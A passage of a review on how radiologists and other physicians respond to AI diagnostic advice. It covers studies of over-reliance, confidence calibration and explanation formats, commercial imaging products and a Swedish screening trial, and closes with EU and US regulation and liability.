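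Trust was also not clearly related to willingness to change a diagnosis. After seeing all the AI's output, radiographers said they would change their minds in only 2 of 216 decisions and might do so in another 35.

### What physicians look at when advice is wrong

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked during a simulated prescribing task that involved no X-rays. The doctors examined a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, together with four kinds of explanation, and could revise their own.

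Doctors glanced at the screen with the AI's output an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra glances were at the recommendation itself. They glanced at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. This difference was not significant, but 19 doctors were too few to rule out a real effect. The doctors rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how often they looked at the explanations.

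One possible reason is that the doctors recognised unsafe advice by comparing it with the dose they had already chosen, so they had little need for the AI's reasons. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also reports that doctors paid more attention to unsafe advice than to safe advice, but no more attention to its explanations. They stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one, and a colleague could persuade a minority to follow unsafe advice.

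In a May 2026 experiment, Han, Ouyang and colleagues tested explanations meant to make people check the X-ray again (*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*). They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card had no heatmap or confidence score.

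When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the card moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, at 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. They accepted wrong advice without any recorded check, such as zooming in or opening the card, in 31.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those without the card. This last comparison slightly favours the card, because opening it counted as a check.

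The extra checking led to few extra corrections. Participants rejected wrong advice in 95 of 168 decisions with the card (56.5%) and 86 of 168 without it (51.2%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Looking at the right place may not be enough for someone who cannot tell whether the angle is blunted.

### Recording one's own reading first

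*Show me the evidence* divides the remedies for over-reliance on AI into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by requiring them to make a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. Others help people understand how reliable the AI is, for instance by showing its confidence.

Studies of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms give one reason to have physicians read the images before seeing a model's advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists who saw the marks from the start read faster than those without the software but detected fewer cancers. But looking at the images first is not enough. In the experiment that compared boxes with example images, physicians studied the X-rays before they saw any advice, and they still gave the right diagnosis in only about a quarter of the cases where the advice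 was wrong.

Writing down a diagnosis may be a stronger protection, because the physician then has to change it deliberately. Rainey and colleagues' 12 radiographers did this and hardly ever changed their minds. The 20 radiologists in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) did the same when looking for nodules (small lumps) in chest CT scans. They changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's findings. Seven of those changes corrected wrong advice, and one replaced right advice with wrong advice.

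The AI therefore rarely misled these radiologists, but it also led them to correct only 7 of the 46 assessments that were wrong at first. Recording a diagnosis first might protect physicians from bad advice partly by making them resist all advice. Neither study can show whether this happened, because neither had a comparison group that saw the AI's output from the start.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

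A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of 100 diagnoses given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60%, so 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. A physician working alone gets about 75 right in each group. The physician would therefore get about 150 of the 200 right by either ignoring the model or always following it. Following it only when its confidence is 90% would raise the total to about 165. But if an overconfident model gave 90% for all 200, the physician could not tell which diagnoses to follow and would gain nothing.

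Calibration is not enough. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence can't help a physician tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration can also hide bias. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for 100 patients, and is right about 72 of the 80 men and 8 of the 20 women. It is calibrated for the whole group, since 80 diagnoses are right, but it is wrong about most of the women. Developers would have to check calibration separately for men and women to find this bias.

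The wording of a confidence label can also mislead. Ewals and colleagues showed radiologists the chance that a nodule flagged as malignant was malignant. "High confidence" meant a chance of only 38%, so most nodules with that label would be benign. A radiologist who saw only the label could easily have assumed that most were malignant. All 20 radiologists saw both the label and the number, so the study does not show how much the number helped.

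Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how showing the AI's confidence affected clinicians, apparently the same 28 as in their earlier paper. When the confidence shown was below 90%, the clinicians trusted and agreed with the AI less, and took longer, than when they saw no confidence figure. People should respond this way if the AI makes more errors when its confidence is low.

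The paper also concludes that high confidence led to over-reliance and lowered accuracy, but the evidence is weak. High confidence did not significantly raise trust or agreement, and the reported fall in accuracy was only 1.5 points. The paper gives this fall as significant but an 8.7-point fall with low confidence as far from significant, so the two p-values may have been swapped. The display of confidence also changed along with the order of the images, so this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one.

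Clinicians seem to want to know how reliable a model's explanations are and how uncertain its prediction is. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants said they might not trust the explanations, and so would not use them in practice, because they were shown neither.

### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Most software gives one diagnosis and reasons to believe it. It could instead present the evidence for each of several diagnoses and let the physician decide. For a possible fracture in a child's wrist, the software might point to a dark line across the bone as evidence of a fracture, and to the line's smooth edges and position as evidence of a normal growth plate. Seeing the evidence for both gives the physician a reason to look at the image again before accepting either diagnosis.

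*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach, which it compares to a judge hearing both sides. Experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Confidence also rose on these cases, which is useful only when the diagnosis is right. Less experienced clinicians benefited less, perhaps because weighing two arguments was too demanding. The gain in accuracy is only just significant and applies to one group of clinicians and one kind of case, so it needs replication.

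The result resembles an earlier one by the same team, in which showing similar X-rays for both possible diagnoses seemed to help specialists more than residents. Cabitza and colleagues call such explanations "pro-hoc" because they support each possible outcome instead of a single piece of advice. If the pattern is real, this format may suit radiologists better than junior doctors, who probably need the most help.

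Physicians may also dislike explanations that rule out other diagnoses. In the study of argumentative explanations, people often explained a diagnosis this way, but experts gave such explanations low scores. Ratings are a poor guide to what improves decisions, so the format should be tested for its effect on accuracy rather than dropped.

### Training

Ewals and colleagues gave each radiologist a tutorial with three CT scans that showed an obvious cancer, false alarms and missed nodules. The radiologists' average score on questions about what the AI could and could not do rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. Using the AI afterwards did not raise the score further, which suggests that people do not quickly learn a model's weaknesses through experience. A version of the tutorial with a quiz worked no better.

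Everyone in the study received a tutorial, so the study does not show whether tutorials reduced over-reliance. The type of tutorial made no significant difference to how often the radiologists changed their assessments, but the groups of ten may have been too small to detect a difference.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested a lighter form of training. Before the mammography task, they showed radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or showed them no video. The four groups made similar errors. A general warning does not help a radiologist identify which suggestion is wrong, and it may lead them to reject good advice as well. Examples of a model's typical mistakes, as in the Dutch tutorial, seem more promising, especially if they include the kinds of patient for whom the model is biased.

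Ewals and colleagues also found that trust fell among radiologists who were shown each nodule's size, shape and other characteristics as an explanation. Some had noticed that the AI gave different probabilities of cancer to nodules with similar characteristics. Losing trust in an inconsistent AI would be reasonable. But two radiologists, not the AI, had described the characteristics, so the apparent inconsistency may have come from an explanation that was not faithful to the model. Teaching physicians to look for contradictions will help only if the explanation reflects what the model used.

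### Showing that the views disagree

When a multi-view model's views support different diagnoses, the disagreement is another warning sign. Rainey and colleagues' model averaged the scores of all the images in an examination and called the result abnormal if the average was above 0.5. Two images with scores of 0.95 and 0.15 average 0.55, even though one strongly suggests an abnormality and the other suggests none. Two images with scores of 0.56 and 0.54 have the same average, but the model is unsure about both. The radiographers saw the verdict "abnormal" in either case.

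Showing the separate scores could help in the same way as calibrated confidence if the model is right more often when the views agree than when they disagree. Developers can check this on past examinations before they show physicians any warning.

A physician might treat every disagreement as an error and dismiss correct diagnoses of lesions that show in only one view. A better display would also mark where the finding should appear in the other view and indicate whether normal anatomy could be hiding it there. Like the card in Han and colleagues' experiment, this would prompt the physician to look at the images again.

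A fair test would need to include both correct diagnoses of lesions visible in only one view and false alarms caused by overlapping tissue. The views disagree in both cases, but the physician should accept the model's diagnosis in the first and reject it in the second. If the display made physicians reject more false alarms only by making them reject more true lesions too, it would replace over-reliance on the model with under-reliance.

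## What has been observed in hospitals, and what the law requires

The software hospitals can buy is simpler than most designs researchers have proposed. It generally draws boxes on X-rays and gives scores. Studies of such software in use provide more evidence on whether the whole product helps than on whether its marks help.

### What the products show

In the United States, a company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that marks disease on X-rays. The FDA publishes a summary of each device, in which the manufacturer describes what users see.

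BoneView, a French product that looks for fractures, accepts frontal, lateral and, for some joints, oblique views. According to the FDA's summary (2023), it returns an annotated copy of every image, with a solid box around a definite fracture and a dotted box around a suspected one. A solid box means more than 90% confidence and a dotted box 50–90%, according to Grand Challenge's *BoneView*, a register entry with information from the company. A summary table lists the examination as positive if any image has a solid box, and as doubtful if the images have only dotted ones.

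The verdict is therefore a form of late fusion that keeps only the highest score. A physician can see which view produced it, which is not possible with many research models. But two dotted boxes around the same crack, one on each view, still give "doubtful", the weakness of late fusion described earlier. More views also increase the risk of a false alarm. If each view of a healthy wrist had an independent 3% chance of a false solid box, the verdict from three views would have an 8.7% chance of being a false positive.

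The "50–90% confidence" of a dotted box is easy to mistake for the chance of a fracture. In tests of the software alone on adults, 84.1% of examinations with a fracture had a solid box and 92.8% had a box of either kind. Without a fracture, the figures were 6.8% and 18.9%. So 8.7% of examinations with a fracture and 12.1% of those without had only dotted boxes. If 300 of 1,000 patients had a fracture, about 111 patients would get only dotted boxes, and about 26 of them (24%) would have a fracture. That compares with 4% of patients with no box, so a dotted box is worth a second look. But the chance of a fracture would still be far below 50–90%, at least with the version the FDA assessed.

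The same company's chest product, ChestView, draws boxes on copies of the frontal and lateral images. The summary from the FDA (2025) lists four labels for the boxes, including "nodule" and "consolidation". A line below the images gives the total number of boxes, so a nodule marked on both views would presumably count as two. Neither summary describes a link between a box on one view and a box on another.

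Transpara, a mammography product, links corresponding regions in different views, marks each suspicious region with a score from 1 to 100, and scores the whole examination from 1 to 10 (FDA, 2024). According to an older summary copied by Innolitics, a radiologist can point at a marked region to see its score and, if the software has found one, the matching region in the other view. Other companies design the screens that display Transpara's results, so some hospitals may not have this function.

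*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* reports that Transpara's examination score depends on the highest score within the examination. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, any region that scored 60 or more put the examination in the top category. A radiologist can therefore trace the examination score to a particular finding, but cannot see why the network rated that region as suspicious.

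Other mammography software only scores each view. AuntMinnie reproduces an example in which the software outlined an area on both views of a healthy woman's left breast and gave each a 35% suspicion of cancer. A radiologist might take these as two independent warnings, although both could come from the same harmless tissue.

Some products, such as the commercial chest tool with coloured location maps described earlier, offer more than boxes. Harrison.Rad 1.5, which drafts whole reports, is not yet one of them.

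### Heatmaps in two emergency departments

In March 2020, two emergency departments in Southern California began showing physicians a heatmap beside each frontal chest X-ray. During the first wave of the pandemic, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues asked physicians about 202 of these X-rays (*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, 2020).

The map's colours showed the network's estimate of the probability of pneumonia at each pixel. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, the map was therefore the model's output rather than an explanation of a separate diagnosis. The team chose the map over a single number so that physicians would weigh it against the rest of the patient's case.

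Physicians said that the map had contributed to their decisions for 41 of the 202 X-rays (20%). They could name more than one kind of decision:

| Decision to which the map contributed | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Treatment | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| Length of stay in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

The map thus played some part in the final diagnosis in about 3% of cases. Several physicians also said the map had led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive, for patients who might otherwise have gone undiagnosed.

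Carlile and colleagues did not measure whether the physicians' decisions were right, so a heatmap that misled a physician would also count as having contributed to the decision. This may have happened, because the network's specificity in earlier testing was 72.6%, or about 27 false alarms per 100 X-rays without pneumonia. Physicians could also decline the survey, and the 202 answers came from only 45 of them. The study had no comparison group, so it is evidence that physicians sometimes use a heatmap at work, but not that it helps them.

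### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence from real use comes from a randomised trial of Transpara in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes what the radiologists saw. The figures in this table for cancers found after screening are calculated from the published rates.

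| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening or within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared later in that group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without AI. That may mean earlier detection, overdiagnosis or both. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which favours earlier detection.

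The AI changed the work of screening in several ways:

1. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score in their list of cases and beside the images.
4. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious regions and scored each one. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
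5. Radiologists had instructions to recall women whose examinations were in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The marks come closest to an explanation. About 70% of examinations had none, because roughly a tenth of examinations received each score. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial supports the five changes together and cannot separate the effect of the marks. The instruction to recall may have mattered a great deal. The top 1% was about 530 women, and if radiologists recalled nearly all of them, those women would account for almost half of the 1,110 recalls.

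Hernström and colleagues show an example in which the software circled a 5 mm cancer, but they do not state in the caption whether the radiologist had already noticed it. Researchers could measure how much the marks help by randomly hiding them for half of the examinations with scores of 8 or more and keeping everything else the same.

Unlike many reader experiments, the trial used the same 16 radiologists for both groups, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. Differences in skill between radiologists are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

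*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports on a second prospective trial. Among women recalled after a discussion between readers, cancer was more common when the AI had flagged the mammogram than when a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate, or the readers may have dismissed its weaker flags more readily than a colleague's. In either case, the result does not show whether an explanation helped the readers decide.

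### A pneumothorax product in a simulation

hChestXR, a Turkish product, had been in routine use in a hospital emergency department for about 18 months when Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested how physicians respond to it. Their study was an online simulation, not a record of that use. They showed 231 emergency physicians 20 frontal chest X-rays, half of them with a collapsed lung. The physicians answered first without the software and then with its output, a coloured box and a score out of 100 when it had found a pneumothorax.

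The share of answers in which physicians wanted a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7% after they saw the software's output. Part of this rise probably comes from the way the team counted. Before the output appeared, only the answer "not sure, I would order a CT" counted as wanting a scan. A physician who recognised the pneumothorax and had planned a scan all along therefore counted as wanting one only afterwards.

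In cases with a small pneumothorax, physicians at first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the box, they ordered a scan in 211 of these cases (62%), so the box and score can change a physician's mind. But every output in the simulation was correct, so the study, like the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cannot show whether physicians judged the images better or just followed the model more often. The study also had no group that saw the score without the box.

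### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. As *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* summarises it, the Act requires manufacturers to design these devices so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's performance, limits and record-keeping, and how people should oversee it. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it and must remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

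The Act does not require a heatmap, and a heatmap alone would not satisfy it, because a radiologist cannot learn from it how often the model is wrong or for which patients. A heatmap might help radiologists interpret the output, but separately scaled maps could make the output harder to interpret, and an explanation that increased over-reliance would work against the duty of oversight. A product with no heatmap might comply if its scores had a clear meaning and its instructions were good.

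These duties do not yet apply to X-ray software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. It also made three other changes or clarifications that matter for hospitals:

- If a company has put a model of device on the market before that date, it can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new copy of an old product in 2029 that does not meet them.
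- Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age. This may include software for some public hospitals.
- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping duties. The duties on transparency and oversight are among those it may limit, provided that overall protection does not fall.

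The law already requires companies and hospitals to take measures to help their staff understand the AI they use, though they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. A tutorial like the one Ewals and colleagues gave radiologists would be a sensible way to meet this duty, whereas a heatmap has no bearing on it.

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but not of decisions made with medical devices. EU data protection law requires that people be told about certain automated decisions, including the logic involved and the likely consequences, but it does not give patients a general right to a technical explanation of every diagnosis made with AI. Even where this duty to inform applies, a heatmap would seldom be enough, because most patients could not interpret one.

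### What US law requires

American law exempts some software that advises physicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a physician can independently review the basis of each recommendation. The exemption excludes any software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap to an X-ray model would not exempt the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that such software remains under FDA control however well its outputs are explained.

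In the FDA's categories, marks on an image are the software's purpose, not reasons for a diagnosis. ChestView belongs to a category of devices that highlight parts of an image or "in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to them. A heatmap could do this even if it did not reflect what the model used. Under the definition for fracture software, the device may provide the location and characteristics of a fracture, while the clinician makes the main decisions. So the summaries for BoneView, ChestView and Transpara report how well the software finds disease, which is useful evidence about a box but not about what determined the score.

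The FDA has also published guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators. The 2021 principles encourage developers to tell users about a model's training data and its performance in different groups of patients. The June 2024 principles add the model's intended use, its limits and, where appropriate, how it works. Neither set is binding, but they increasingly influence what companies submit for clearance.

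A heatmap would provide almost none of this information. The principles mostly cover information about the model as a whole, which can reveal more than a reason for one diagnosis, as the patients' ages did in the lumbar spine study.

### Liability when a physician overrules the software

The makers' documents leave the decision to the physician. Transpara's indications for use, for example, warn against basing decisions about a patient's care solely on its analysis. A physician who follows wrong advice from the software therefore cannot count on that as a defence. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgements, but clinicians, hospitals, manufacturers and others may share legal liability, depending on the country and the circumstances.

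This leaves open how a court would treat a physician who overruled correct advice. The software's marks could become evidence, since BoneView can send its annotated images to the hospital's image archive. If a physician dismisses a box and the patient turns out to have a fracture, the archived image may show that the software had marked the right place. In hindsight, the mistake could look less excusable than if there had been no software. But the archive may also hold many false boxes that physicians were right to dismiss, and a court would need to know how common these are to judge the decision fairly.

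Under the Swedish trial's rule for the top 1% of examinations, radiologists had to recall the woman unless they saw an obvious false alarm. If a hospital adopted such a rule, a radiologist who departed from it might have to defend the decision later.

Physicians could protect themselves by recording why they disagreed with the model. This is easier when the model marks a specific area than when it gives only a probability. A physician can write, for example, "The box surrounds a normal growth plate," and another doctor can check that against the X-ray. But fear of liability could also push physicians to accept doubtful marks and order more scans, even when their own reading was right.
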